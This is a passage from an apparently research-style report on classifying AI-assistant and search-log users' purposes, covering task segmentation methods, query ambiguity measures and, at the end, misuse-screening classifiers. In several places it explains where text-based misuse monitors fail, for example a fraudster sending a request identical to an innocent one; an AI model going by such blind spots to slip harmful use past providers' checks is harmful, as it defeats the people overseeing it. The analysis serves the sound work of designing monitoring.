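The more recent studies give less evidence that their labels are accurate. Counts and colleagues used an "eyes-off" system in which nobody could read the conversations. They refined their classifier on examples from WildChat, but they don't report how often its purpose labels match a person's. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* likewise says that its researchers did not read users' messages. They tested their classifiers on 149 WildChat conversations, on which the human annotators often disagreed, according to a critique in Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*. These arrangements protect users' privacy,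 but they mean that nobody has checked the labels against the conversations they describe.

Some researchers have asked users directly. *Understanding User Experience in Large Language Model Interactions* (2024) took the categories from Bing Chat, revised them using public ChatGPT logs and put them to 411 people in a survey. *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2024) checked its categories against situations that 712 users described. Such surveys can show that people recognise a category as something they do, but not that a classifier has put a particular conversation in the right category. To test that, researchers would need to collect conversations and ask each user, soon afterwards, what the answer was for. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) has some of what this requires, since it sorts students' prompts into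 the same categories that the students used to report how they had used ChatGPT.

Another approach is to see whether the labels predict what users do. Wang and colleagues found that finance conversations labelled as learning had 1.8 times the odds of containing a repeated request, after adjusting for other factors, while those labelled as simple retrieval had 0.81 times the odds. This is some evidence that the two labels describe different activities, although annotators find them hard to separate. The evidence is weak because the classifier read the whole conversation, so it may have chosen the learning label because the user kept asking for an explanation. In health conversations, the learning label did not predict repetition.

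### Overlapping, rare and concealed purposes

Many disagreements between annotators come from overlap between categories. In the test by Shah and colleagues, 13 of the two annotators' 20 disagreements were over whether a conversation was retrieval or learning. The researchers note that learning from a search tool always involves retrieval, so the boundary depends on how far the user goes beyond retrieval. Wan and colleagues found similar confusion between general advice and technical help.

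Allowing several labels avoids a forced choice, but annotators must then decide when to stop adding them. When annotators could choose every purpose that applied, kappa between GPT-4 and the human consensus fell to 0.27, mainly because GPT-4 added more labels than people did. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of assistants that search the web, limits the labels to one primary and one secondary purpose.

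Rare purposes tend to disappear at several stages. Shah and colleagues recommend dropping or merging subcategories that have too few examples, and suggest that a category with very few cases may not be worth keeping. Wang and colleagues combined three kinds of request to carry out or automate something because all three were uncommon, and they left out health conversations to which the classifier assigned no purpose. These choices are reasonable for describing typical use but work badly for finding misuse, which is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 served a fraud, the roughly 5,750 that Wan and colleagues used to build their taxonomy would contain, on average, fewer than one such conversation. The much larger Copilot sample would contain about 18, while its "ambiguous or other" category holds some 14,000 prompts.

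A taxonomy can miss rare purposes even if few conversations fall into its "other" category. GPT-4 assigned more than 99.5% of Bing conversations to Wan and colleagues' ten categories, but a category as broad as "content creation" covers almost any request to write something. Clustering tools such as Anthropic's Clio can reveal groups of conversations that nobody had thought to look for, though a group still needs enough similar conversations to stand out.

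A taxonomy can also omit harmful purposes by design. Wan and colleagues filtered out about 4% of the conversations before the model proposed any categories. Not all of these would have had a harmful purpose, since the filters also removed content that was merely inappropriate. But Shah and colleagues considered a category too small if its share was below 2%, so the removed conversations might well have been numerous enough for a category of their own. Providers generally leave such conversations to separate misuse classifiers.

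A concealed purpose is harder to classify because the definitions in these taxonomies describe what a user requests. Someone who invents a job applicant is still requesting a cover letter, so "content creation" is a correct label even though it leaves out the fraud. Adding a "fraud" label would help only when users mention the fraud or their requests make it obvious. An annotator who follows the rule to go by the text would still have to give a careful impostor's request the same label as an adviser's genuine one.

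## Dividing a stream of prompts into tasks

Evidence about a user's purpose often lies in how several requests fit together, so a provider has to work out which requests belong to the same task. Much of the research on this problem used search logs, which contain little more than the queries, their times, the results and the clicks.

### The time gap

The oldest method uses only timing. Catledge and Pitkow's 25.5-minute cut-off came from a study of general web browsing, but many researchers later applied it to searches. Ye and Wilson report that He and Göker found the best cut-off to be between 10 and 15 minutes, and that Google starts a new session after 30 minutes of inactivity, at the end of the day or when the traffic source changes. A 30-minute cut-off later became the usual choice in research on search logs.

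Lucchese, Orlando and colleagues (2013), in *Discovering Tasks from Search Engine Query Logs*, calculated a cut-off from AOL users' searches from 2006. They fitted a curve to the gaps between consecutive queries and chose the length that 84.1% of gaps fell below, which was 26 minutes. This is close to Catledge and Pitkow's figure, but 84.1% is the share of values up to one standard deviation above the mean in a bell curve, and these gaps do not follow one. A threshold of 90% would have given about 59 minutes on the same fitted curve.

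A fixed gap can split a single task into pieces. Klinkner and Jones (2011), *Segmentation of Search Topics in Query Logs*, a Yahoo patent, includes a log of 17 queries from one night in 2007. The first ten are about hiking near San Francisco, and the last seven, after a break of well over an hour, are about car repairs. A 30-minute gap separates the two subjects correctly, but a 15-minute gap cuts the log into five pieces. Google's end-of-day rule would divide the hiking searches at midnight.

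Time gaps are almost useless for dividing the hiking searches into tasks. Queries about two different places, Lobos Creek and China Camp, came three seconds apart, while the user returned to a general search for hikes 39 minutes after the previous one. A time cutoff short enough to separate the Lobos Creek and China Camp queries would also split almost everything else.

People also search at different speeds, so *Identification of User Sessions with Hierarchical Agglomerative Clustering* (Murray, Lin and Chowdhury, 2006) sets a separate threshold for each user. The method sorts the gaps between a user's searches from shortest to longest and calculates how many standard deviations each gap lies above the average of the shorter ones. The gap with the highest number becomes the threshold, and any gap at least that long starts a new session.

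In one example, the gaps between nine queries are 2, 4, 28, 3, 7, 30, 1 and 9 minutes. The six gaps shorter than 28 minutes have a mean of 4.3 minutes and a standard deviation of 3.1, so the 28-minute gap is 7.7 standard deviations above their mean. No other gap is more than 3.5 standard deviations above the mean of the gaps shorter than it. The threshold is therefore 28 minutes, and splitting the queries at gaps of at least that length gives three sessions of three queries each. A rule that required more than 30 minutes of inactivity would have found only one session.

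Murray and colleagues compared the method with human judgments of 102 AOL users' histories. It placed 854 breaks, of which 831 were correct, and missed another 263, giving a precision of 97% and a recall of 76%. A fixed 20-minute gap had a precision of 85% and a recall of 99.5%. The researchers emphasise precision, but the fixed gap has the higher F1, at 0.91 against 0.85. This ranking could easily reverse in a larger sample, because at most three people, fewer than 3% of the users, accounted for 60% of the missed breaks.

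Even a perfect version of this method would find only periods of activity. Murray and colleagues intended this, since they wanted to study the timing of searches separately from their content. A provider that wants to find tasks has to look at the text of the prompts as well.

### Goals and missions

Jones and Klinkner (2008), in *Beyond the Session Timeout*, used the text and timing of two queries to decide whether they served the same need. They grouped queries into goals and missions. A goal is a single need for information, which may take one or more queries. A mission is a set of one or more related goals, roughly a whole task in which each goal is a step. In the hiking log, the hiking mission has five goals: finding trails in general and looking up four particular places.

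Human editors marked the goals and missions in a random sample of activity from a major search engine. Users interleaved 17% of the tasks with others, and 20% had a hierarchical structure. When Jones and Klinkner tried to find task boundaries with a time gap alone, no gap length gave a precision above 70%.

They then trained classifiers on the editors' labels to make four kinds of predictions about pairs of queries. For consecutive queries, the classifiers predict whether a new goal starts between them and whether a new mission does. For any two queries by the same user, they predict whether the queries share a goal and whether they share a mission. These last two predictions are needed because a boundary shows that the user has left a task, but not whether they have returned to an earlier one.

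The patent describes four groups of evidence about a pair:

- The length of time between the queries, and whether the user typed anything else between them.
- The words and letters they share. One measure counts the words in common. Another, edit distance, counts the single-character changes needed to turn one query into the other and divides by the length of the longer query.
- How often other people type one after the other. "New York hairdresser" and "Tribeca salon" share no words, but the same person may well search for both.
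- The similarity of their results, based on the words in the first 50 pages that the search engine returns for each query.

Popular queries often follow each other by chance, so the third measure has to rule out coincidence. The program calculates the likelihood of the log twice, first assuming that the second query is equally common whether or not the first came before it, and then without that assumption. If the two likelihoods are *L*₁ and *L*₂, the score is −2 ln(*L*₁/*L*₂). A high score suggests that the queries are related.

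The researchers combined the evidence using decision trees and logistic regression. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the edit distance exceeds a certain value, with cut-offs learned from the labelled examples. Logistic regression gives each measure a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability. The patent's version selects eight measures from about 80.

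The table shows the accuracy of single measures in the patent. The baseline is presumably the accuracy a program would get by always giving the more common answer.

| Evidence | New goal | Same goal | New mission | Same mission |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 63.1% | 94.8% | 59.9% | 70.5% |
| Edit distance | 85.0% | 95.2% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| Number of shared words | 80.7% | 94.9% | 79.3% | 78.9% |
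| Similarity of results | 78.5% | 94.8% | 77.1% | 73.0% |
| Chance that users rewrite the first query | 67.1% | 94.8% | 59.9% | 70.5% |

With the measures combined, Jones and Klinkner report 92% accuracy for fine-grained boundaries, well above the 63% baseline for goals. For deciding whether two queries belong to the same task, they report 89–97%. The 97% is presumably for goals, because the baseline for goals is already above 89%. If so, the classifier gained only two or three points there. The 89% for missions is lower but is a gain of about 18 points.

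### Clustering queries into tasks

A classifier that compares queries in pairs may label A and B as the same task, and B and C as the same task, but A and C as different tasks. Dividing the log into tasks therefore requires a further rule for turning these pairwise labels into groups.

Lucchese and colleagues compared several rules. They split the AOL histories at gaps of 26 minutes and asked people from their laboratory who were not otherwise involved in the work to group the queries in each session by task. The annotators discarded meaningless sessions, leaving 307 sessions with 1,424 queries and 554 tasks. Nearly half of the sessions contained more than one task, and those sessions held 74% of the queries.

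Earlier research found less multitasking. Spink and colleagues (2004) cite a study in which almost a third of users of the search engine AlltheWeb multitasked. But that figure isn't directly comparable with the one from Lucchese and colleagues, who counted sessions rather than users. They also drew their sample from the 500 most active AOL users left after removing probable robots.

Their most successful method links every pair of queries in a session and weights each link by how similar the two queries are. It then deletes all links with weights below a threshold, and any queries that are still connected, directly or through others, form a task. To measure similarity, it first compares spelling. If the spelling is not similar enough, it also compares the Wikipedia or Wiktionary articles in which the words appear, which can connect "nba" with "kobe bryant".

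A faster version first joins consecutive similar queries into chains, then compares only the first and last queries of each chain. This reduces the number of comparisons in sessions with a single task. The method assumes that the middle queries add little information about what the user wants, which is reasonable when someone gradually narrows a search.

Treating each session as one task gave an F1 of 0.65 when sessions were split at 26-minute gaps and 0.28 when they were split at five-minute gaps. An existing method that used patterns in the order of queries reached 0.77, and the connected-groups method scored higher still.

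Lucchese and colleagues also show that accuracy on pairs can be misleading. Their best pair classifier labeled 98.7% of 113,474 pairs correctly, but 97.9% of the pairs belonged to different tasks, so a program that never connected anything would have scored almost as well. In identifying pairs from the same task, the classifier's precision was 78% and its recall only 54%.

Grouping by topic can also split one task into several. *Behavior Driven Topic Transition for Search Task Identification* (2016) gives the example of planning a trip, where each part of the planning may have its own topic. The paper proposes learning which topics tend to follow one another in people's searches. This would connect flights with hotels, but it could also connect unrelated topics that many people happen to look up on the same evening.

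### Tasks that continue in later sessions

Some tasks last longer than one session. Researchers often repeat an estimate that such tasks appear in about 10% of search sessions and account for 25% of queries. The estimate comes from *Do You Want to Take Notes?* (Donato, Bonchi and colleagues, 2010), for which Yahoo editors read three days of sessions and counted "research missions", meaning complex needs such as planning a trip or studying an illness. A research mission can last several days, but it can also end within minutes, so the estimate does not measure how many tasks continue across sessions.

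For *Learning to Extract Cross-Session Search Tasks* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2013), three annotators sorted the searches that 1,436 Bing users made over five days into 10,327 tasks. Most tasks (78%) consisted of a single query. Of the rest, 57% (less than 13% of all tasks) continued into another session after a 30-minute break, and 31% were interleaved with other tasks. Tasks with several queries averaged 6.6 queries and 2.8 sessions over more than eight hours. The study left out people with only one session, which probably raised both shares of cross-session tasks.

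In *Modeling and Analysis of Cross-Session Search Tasks* (2011), Kotov, Bennett and colleagues tried to find all of a user's earlier queries on the same task as the current one. They used a week of logs from people who had installed a browser plug-in. For each user, they selected the first task with at least two different queries in the first two days. A program added related queries to each query, then compared words to label the queries on that task. People corrected the labels for 1,218 users.

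The corrections more than doubled the number of queries on the selected tasks, from about 7,000 to 14,500. For example, the program had grouped several searches for peanut butter recipes but missed "pb&j" and "fluffernutter". A logistic regression classifier had an F1 of 0.72–0.74 on the program's labels but only 0.67 on the corrected ones, because the connections people added were the hardest to see in the words. Testing on automatic labels can therefore overstate a classifier's performance.

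Kotov and colleagues also tried to predict whether a user would return to a task. In their larger sample, about 16% did. The best classifier was right 87% of the time, but always predicting "no" would have been right 84% of the time, and the classifier identified only 31% of those who returned. A provider that deletes its record when a task seems finished would lose the earlier part of many tasks that continue.

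### Six queries, divided three ways

Wang, Song and colleagues illustrate the problem with six queries from one Bing user. The table adds the groups you would get by splitting the queries at 30-minute gaps and by matching shared words.

| Time, May 2012 | Query | By time gap | By shared words | By task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29th, 14:06 | bank of america | 1 | A | Banking |
| 29th, 14:11 | sas | 1 | B | Shoes |
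| 29th, 14:12 | sas shoes | 1 | B | Shoes |
| 30th, 10:19 | credit union | 2 | C | Banking |
| 30th, 12:25 | 6pm.com | 3 | D | Shoes |
| 30th, 12:49 | coupon for 6pm | 3 | D | Shoes |

Splitting by time gap wrongly merges the bank and shoe tasks on the first day and wrongly separates each task from its continuation on the second. Grouping by shared words makes no false connections, but it leaves four groups instead of two because the spelling of a shoe brand doesn't connect it with an online shop that sells it.

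A program needs knowledge from outside the text to group the four shoe queries. "Sas" could mean a software company or a British army unit, but "sas shoes" came 12 seconds later, which suggests San Antonio Shoes. The shop 6pm.com also sells shoes, so search results for it should resemble those for "sas shoes". The last query, "coupon for 6pm", then joins the group because it contains the shop's name, although it has almost nothing in common with "sas".

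Wang, Song and colleagues built their method on this kind of reasoning. The method links each query to the one earlier query it matches best, or marks it as the start of a new task. Queries connected by links, directly or through other queries, form a task. The program learns how to weigh the evidence by training on logs that people have already divided into tasks. Because it compares each query only with earlier ones, it can place a new query without revising its earlier decisions.

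The correct answer in the last column is an annotator's interpretation, which nobody checked with the user. Someone who visits their bank's website and searches for a credit union the next day may be moving their savings, or may be doing two unrelated things. Cohen's kappa for agreement between annotators ranged from 0.68 to 0.77 across the study's three pairs.

### From pairs to whole tasks

The same six queries show why boundary accuracy is a poor measure of how well a method recovers whole tasks. The user could have changed task at five points and did so at three. Grouping by shared words classifies all five points correctly, for a boundary accuracy of 100%, but recovers neither task because it detects each change of task but not the return to an earlier one. The time-gap method classifies four of the five correctly and also recovers neither task.

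For pairs of queries, the best-match method's precision and recall were both about 0.93. Wang, Song and colleagues also compared whole tasks, by matching each predicted task with at most one real task and measuring how much their contents overlapped. On that test, the method's F1 was only 0.59. The scores differ partly because the pair measures ignore single-query tasks, which were most of the tasks.

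Small errors also build up as a task gets longer. Suppose a program links each new prompt to an earlier one in the same task, and its mistakes are independent. A task of 20 prompts needs 19 correct links. The table shows the chance that the program keeps the whole task together.

| Accuracy of each link | 5 prompts | 20 prompts | 100 prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 92% | 72% | 21% | 0.03% |
| 97% | 89% | 56% | 5% |
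| 99% | 96% | 83% | 37% |

Real mistakes are not independent, and a wrongly split task can still be useful. If the only error comes halfway through a task of 20 prompts, the provider has two records of ten prompts each. But long tasks are the most likely to be wrongly split, and combining the evidence would help most with them.

False connections can do more damage. A history of 1,000 prompts contains 499,500 pairs. Lucchese and colleagues' best classifier wrongly connected about 0.3% of pairs from different tasks. If nearly all the pairs in this history came from different tasks, that rate would produce about 1,500 false connections. A method that keeps every connection could easily merge most of the history into one task.

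This seems to be what happened when Wang, Song and colleagues tried the connected-groups method on logs that covered several days. It had the highest recall for pairs, at 0.98, but its F1 for whole tasks was 0.48, the lowest of the five main methods. The best-match rule limits this problem by allowing each query only one link to an earlier query. A provider looking for misuse spread over many sessions still has to work with tasks that are partly broken up or merged. All these methods start from one user's history, so they cannot join a task divided between accounts.

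### Conversations with assistants

A reader commenting on *Finding task boundaries in search logs* (2008), a blog post about Jones and Klinkner's paper, suggested that search engines offer a button for starting a new session. AI assistants have such a button, so each conversation is a ready-made unit whose boundaries are partly the user's choice.

Users do not always start a new chat when they change task. Wang, Bilal and Zaman split long ChatGPT and Gemini sessions by their uncommon words and got about 395,000 units, averaging fewer than three prompts each. Their rule leaves short sessions whole, so it misses any change of task within them. In longer sessions, it always keeps a short prompt with the one before, which sensibly keeps "make it shorter" with the draft it refers to.

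Other recent studies ask a language model to do the dividing, but their instructions differ. Suppose that a user works on a cover letter, asks about the weather and goes back to the letter:

- *Mind the Goal* (2025) has a model decide whether each turn starts a new goal, and defines a goal as an unbroken run of turns. The return to the letter would begin a third goal.
- *ShareChat* (2025), which presents a collection of chatbot conversations, has a model list the user's distinct goals in order. The list could correctly have two entries, but it does not record which prompts belong to each.
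- *Twists and Turns* (2026), which concerns long-term memory for AI systems, tells the model to ignore a brief detour that returns to the same subject. The whole exchange would be one unit, with the weather inside it.

All three are reasonable for different purposes. Someone checking whether an assistant answered each question needs small units, while someone keeping a record of a project needs units that don't end whenever the user asks an unrelated question, such as one about the weather.

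The size of a task is also a choice. *Twists and Turns* counts every new experiment as a new unit, even within the same line of research. *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to divide 815 conversations from 105 people working on a large demonstration network. It treated two questions about different devices as separate tasks because the second did not refer back to the first, although both might have been steps in repairing one network. For the careers adviser in the earlier example, a unit could be one letter, one client's application or the whole business. The difference between the adviser and the fraudster appears mainly in the larger units, because seeing it requires comparing letters.

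Some kinds of evidence used to group search queries into tasks carry over to assistant prompts better than others. Prompts are usually longer than queries, so shared names, files and unusual words can connect them more reliably. Statistics on which queries follow each other are less useful, because two people rarely type the same long prompt. When an assistant answers from its own knowledge, there are no search results to compare, though comparing its replies may work instead.

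The time between prompts is weaker evidence of where a task begins or ends when software agents send requests on a user's behalf. *TRACE* (2026), a system for finding out why conversations with an assistant went wrong, groups a follow-up with the previous question if it arrives within 30 seconds and stays on the same topic. This rule is plausible for a person who has just read an answer, but an agent may send hundreds of requests within 30 seconds, or pause for an hour while a program runs and then continue the same task.

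A threshold for each user does not solve this. If an agent's gaps are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 5 seconds, the last is 29 standard deviations above the average of the others, so Murray and colleagues' method would treat the five-second gap as the start of a new session. Researchers on search logs could avoid the problem by removing automated traffic. Lucchese and colleagues discarded accounts whose queries no person could plausibly have produced, including one that averaged almost two queries a minute, day and night, for three months. A provider of AI models cannot discard automated traffic when agents are among its ordinary customers.

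The text of an agent's requests may also be misleading. Many agents probably begin every request with the same long instructions, which would make unrelated tasks look alike. Ignoring the repeated part and comparing uncommon words should help, but requests from several agents working on one project may have few words in common. If the agent's developer attaches an identifier to each run, the provider can group requests by run without guessing, although a run may contain several tasks or only part of one.

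## Measuring how ambiguous a request is

A provider can group a user's requests correctly and still misread one of them. Designers of search experiments long assumed that each request expressed a single need. Spärck-Jones, Robertson and Sanderson, in *Ambiguous requests* (2007), pointed out that this is far from true of real search engines. Santos, Macdonald and Ounis, in *Search Result Diversification* (2015), describe three levels of clarity, with James Bond as the example:

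- "Bond" has several senses. It could mean a debt security, a string quartet or the fictional spy.
- "James Bond" has one obvious sense but several aspects. The user might want books, films or games.
- "James Bond books" is clear.

A clear request can still serve several purposes. One person may want the books as a present, and another may want them for an essay about the Cold War. The careers adviser and the employment fraudster from the earlier example can both clearly ask for a cover letter.

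Ambiguity of purpose matters most for detecting misuse, but search researchers have mainly measured ambiguity of sense and aspect. A search engine can handle those by showing a mix of results. Purpose matters less in search, since the same page of results will satisfy people who want the Bond books for different reasons.

### How many queries are ambiguous

Several studies, using very different methods, put the share of ambiguous queries at around 16%. In *Identifying ambiguous queries in web search* (2007), Song, Luo and colleagues had people sort queries using a taxonomy of ambiguity, then trained a classifier on those labels. It classified 87% of the labelled queries correctly, and they estimated that about 16% of the queries in a real search log were ambiguous.

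An error rate of 13% is large compared with a share of 16%. A classifier that wrongly flags 13% of unambiguous queries and misses 13% of ambiguous ones would flag 16% of a log in which only 4% of queries were ambiguous. If it mostly missed ambiguous queries instead, the estimated share could be too low. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which mistakes the classifier makes and whether the researchers correct for them.

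In *Ambiguous queries* (2008), Sanderson instead used reference works to identify ambiguous queries. He searched a 2006 log for queries that exactly matched a Wikipedia disambiguation page, which lists the different things a name can refer to, or an entry in WordNet, a database of word senses. Santos and colleagues report that ambiguous queries made up over 16% of his sample. Those matching Wikipedia pages averaged 7.39 senses, and those matching WordNet entries averaged 2.96. Many contained more than one word, although earlier researchers had assumed that longer queries were mostly unambiguous.

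This method is easy to repeat, but it counts the senses a query could have, whether or not anyone searching has them in mind. Wikipedia lists over 100 meanings of "bond", and most of them probably account for very few searches.

Clough, Sanderson and colleagues, in *Multiple Approaches to Analysing Query Diversity* (2009), looked for signs of ambiguity in what users did. They counted a frequent query if its clicks were spread over many results or if users often reworded it within a minute. Depending on the cut-offs, 9.5% to 16.2% of queries met at least one test, and at most 2.4% met both.

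The three studies agree less closely than Santos and colleagues suggest when they put all three at about 16%. Clough and colleagues' 16.2% is the top of their range, and it includes broad queries as well as those with several senses.

### Click entropy

The usual measure of how widely clicks are spread is click entropy. If *p* is the share of a query's clicks that go to a particular result, the entropy is

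*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum covers every result that received a click. Suppose that half of the clicks go to one result and a quarter to each of two others. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. If every click went to the same result it would be 0, and if four results shared the clicks equally it would be 2.

High entropy can mean that different people want different things, or that everyone wants to look at several pages. *Query Ambiguity Revisited* (Wang and Agichtein, 2010) separates these cases by also averaging the entropy of each user's clicks across users. In the invented example below, 100 people send each query.

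| Query | Clicks | Overall entropy | Average entropy per user |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Two senses | 50 people click only page A and 50 click only page B | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| One broad need | All 100 people click both pages | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Real queries show the same pattern. In a log of 15 million MSN queries, "lyrics" had an overall entropy of 2.26 and "people" had 1.73. The average entropy per user was 0.317 for "lyrics" and 0.007 for "people". Someone looking for lyrics may try several sites, whereas someone who types "people" usually wants one particular site, such as *People* magazine or the bank People's United. Wang and Agichtein do not state the base of their logarithms, so these values can be compared with each other but not necessarily with the 1.5 bits above.

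They tested the measure on 150 queries that three members of their lab had labelled as clear, informational or ambiguous. Clear queries could be separated from the rest with 90% accuracy. Telling ambiguous queries from informational ones was harder. The best classifier reached 72% with the per-user measures and 68% without them, a difference of about three queries out of 70.

A query can have low entropy and still have more than one meaning. The annotators labelled "ako" ambiguous because it could refer to a company or to the website Army Knowledge Online, but most users clicked the army site. For ranking results, the clicks are probably the better guide, since few people are looking for the company.

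Clough and colleagues found almost no correlation between click entropy and the number of senses a reference work lists for a query. Among queries that users had sent at least 50 times, the correlation was −0.02 for WordNet and 0.07 for Wikipedia. The correlation with the length of the Wikipedia article was slightly stronger, at 0.23, for terms with one dominant sense. Longer articles tend to cover broader subjects, so this fits the idea that click entropy often reflects breadth. Nearly all of the queries with an entropy above 3 were informational.

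They also say that "jaguar", "java" and "bank", which researchers often use as examples of ambiguity, had low entropies of 2.73, 3.73 and 1.68. But the entropy for "java" is above 3, their own threshold for high entropy.

Click entropy only works for queries that many people send. The 14,909 queries that Clough and colleagues analysed were about 0.2% of the distinct queries in the log, but accounted for 28% of all searches. The method would be harder to apply to an AI assistant, because long prompts rarely recur word for word and the assistant usually gives one answer instead of a list of results. A provider could group similar prompts and compare what users did next, but the groups might combine prompts whose small differences matter.

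### Variation between users

Teevan, Dumais and Liebling, in *To Personalize or Not to Personalize* (2008), asked which queries mean different things to different people. They compared people's ratings of search results with behaviour in a large log, and found that queries with more varied clicks tended to have more varied ratings. Clicks also varied for other reasons, including the quality of the results and the user's task.

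A blog post on the study, *To personalize or not to personalize* (2008), quotes its finding that the words of a query alone help to predict how much clicks will vary. The most useful clues were the query's length, the number of suggestions the search engine offered for it and whether it contained part of a web address. The average position of the clicked result was also a strong predictor, and it needs less data than entropy.

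In *Characterizing the Value of Personalizing Search* (2007), Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz asked 15 people to each rate the top 50 search results for about ten queries, according to what they personally would want. When several people rated the same query, they agreed on 56% of the ratings. Three people who chose the query "Microsoft" said in almost the same words that they wanted information about the company, but they agreed on only 62% of the ratings. Of the 31 results that at least one of them rated relevant, only six got the same rating from two or more of them.

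*Potential for Personalization* (2010), a later paper by the same researchers, compares 699 sets of ratings they collected from Microsoft employees with 2.4 million logged searches. It reports that clicks varied less between people than ratings did. People tend to click whatever is at the top of the list, so two users who want different things may click the same result. Click entropy can therefore understate how much users' needs differ.

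They also tried to resolve the ambiguity by comparing the search results with the documents, emails and browsing history on the person's computer, then reordering them. They scored each list from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible order for that person. The ordinary web ranking averaged 0.57 and the best personalised version 0.59. The methods were simple by current standards, but the gain was small even though the system had far more information about each person than their query contained.

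### What clicks leave out

Even a perfect record of what each user wanted to read would not show what they did with it. Suppose 100 people search for a résumé template and all click the same page. The click entropy is 0 whether all 100 are honestly applying for jobs or 99 are and one is inventing applicants.

Even if the purposes were known, entropy would not be a good measure of risk, because it depends on how often each purpose occurs and not on how harmful it is. A request that has a harmless purpose 99% of the time and a harmful one 1% of the time has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, while a request split evenly between two harmless purposes has an entropy of 1 bit.

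### Asking the people who typed the query

Researchers can learn more by asking users what they meant. In the studies by Teevan and colleagues, participants wrote down what they wanted. One explained that "trailblazer" meant the Chevrolet car, which ruled out the basketball team, but did not say whether they wanted prices or safety ratings. Another expanded "UW" to "information about UW", which could still mean the University of Washington or the University of Wisconsin.

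An AI assistant can ask a narrower question, such as which university the user means. Asking should work well for ambiguity of sense and aspect, because users normally want the assistant to understand them. It is less reliable for ambiguity of purpose, because a fraudster can give the same answer as a careers adviser and the provider usually cannot verify it.

The most direct test of outside judges compared their labels with the searchers' own. *Collection and Analysis of Ground Truth Data for Query Intent* (Sappelli, Verberne and colleagues, 2012) describes how the data were collected. Eleven academics and PhD students installed a browser plug-in that recorded their Google queries, and labelled queries from the previous 48 hours. They could leave out any they wanted to keep private, and labelled 605 in total.

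Four of the researchers then acted as outside judges, with at least two judging each query. *Reliability and Validity of Query Intent Assessments* (Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2013) compared the answers on seven dimensions. The figures are Cohen's kappa values.

| Dimension | Between judges | Between judges and searchers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Topic | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Informational, navigational or transactional | 0.29 | 0.09 |
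| Form of result, such as text, image or map | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Importance of a trustworthy source | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Importance of time | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Importance of place | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| How specific an answer the searcher wanted | 0.26 | 0.05 |

The judges agreed with the searchers moderately well on topic and place, but poorly on everything else. The result for time is the most worrying for anyone who relies on agreement between judges, because the judges agreed with each other about as well as annotators often do in this field (0.48) but hardly at all with the searchers. They seem to have shared mistaken assumptions.

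The judges could have been right about most queries despite the low kappa for Broder's three classes. The searchers called about 90% of their queries informational. If the judges did the same, the two groups would agree on 82% of queries by chance, and a kappa of 0.09 would mean they actually agreed on about 84%. But the judges would have been almost unable to pick out the exceptions, which is what matters when looking for misuse.

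The judges could infer little about what searchers wanted from the words of the queries. None of the 33 queries for which the searcher wanted an image contained a word such as "picture", and only two of the 90 most time-sensitive queries contained a word about time. Length didn't help either, since over half of the queries for which the searcher had a very specific goal were only one or two words long. This is compatible with Teevan and colleagues' finding that length helps to predict variation, because each person who types a short query may know exactly what they want while different people want different things.

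Eleven academics are a small and unusual group, and the judges were their colleagues. Judges who knew less about the searchers' work might have done worse. Some of the disagreement may have come from searchers misunderstanding the categories, as happened in the T-Online survey by Lewandowski and colleagues.

None of the seven dimensions covers what the searcher planned to do with the information. Someone researching a medicine for a patient and someone planning to poison a relative could give identical answers on all seven. The study shows that judges often misread what kind of result a person wants, but it doesn't test how well they can infer why the person wants it. They would probably find that harder, because people usually have to indicate in a query what result they want but don't have to say why.

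### The AOL searcher

A long record can also mislead. In August 2006, AOL replaced usernames with numbers and published about 20 million queries from roughly 650,000 users for researchers to study. Reporters from *The New York Times* traced user 4417749 to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, partly through her searches for landscapers in her town and for people with her surname.

Her queries included "hand tremors", "dry mouth", "bipolar" and "nicotine effects on the body". A reader could easily have concluded that she was ill or afraid that she was. She told the reporters that she often looked up medical conditions for her friends, and that one of them was trying to stop smoking.

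The record was detailed enough to identify her but misleading about why she had searched. More queries of the same kind would not have corrected this, because a worried patient and a helpful friend might both look up many symptoms. The wide range of conditions may have hinted that more than one person was involved. The reporters learned the reason by asking her, and she had no obvious motive to mislead them.

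### When the text is identical

A more capable model can reduce many of the errors described above. It may recognise an obscure sense of a word or notice a detail that human judges overlooked. But if innocent and harmful users send identical text, no model or person can distinguish them by that text alone.

Bayes' rule shows what the text can contribute:

odds of misuse after reading = odds before reading × P(text | harmful) / P(text | innocent)

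The last part is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a harmful user sends the text divided by the chance that an innocent user does. If both are equally likely to send it, the ratio is 1 and reading the text doesn't change the probability that the user is harmful.

A request can remain ambiguous even when the ratio is well above 1. Suppose that a provider has 100,000 users, of whom 100 run employment frauds. During a month, 40% of the fraudsters and 2% of the other users send an identical request for a cover letter. The request is 20 times as common among the fraudsters, so it is evidence of fraud. But it comes from 40 fraudsters and 1,998 innocent users, so the chance that a given sender is a fraudster rises only from 0.1% to about 2%.

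A monitor that sees only this text has to give all 2,038 senders the same score. If it flags them all, 98% of its flags fall on innocent people, and if it flags none, it misses all 40 frauds. Flagging senders at random would, on average, catch the same fraction of frauds as of innocent people. A better model could estimate the 2% fraud rate more accurately, but it still could not tell which senders are the frauds, so its AUC within this group would be 0.5.

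Requests from innocent and harmful users can be impossible to tell apart even if they don't match word for word. A different applicant or job doesn't help to distinguish the two groups if such differences are equally common in both. Longer prompts often contain more useful details, but some, such as a changed work history, are noticeable only in comparison with an earlier letter, so the provider needs evidence from outside the single request.

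## Screening single conversations for misuse

When a request could have either an innocent or a harmful purpose, the provider still has to answer or refuse within seconds. Providers leave most of these decisions to classifiers, small AI systems that check each conversation as it happens. These classifiers are the simplest kind of monitor because they assess one conversation at a time and keep no information from earlier ones.

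### From a written policy to a decision

The provider first writes a policy, which Anthropic calls a constitution, listing what the classifier should block and what it should allow. The developers then generate example conversations of both kinds and train the classifier to separate them. The classifier gives each new conversation a score, and the provider chooses the threshold.

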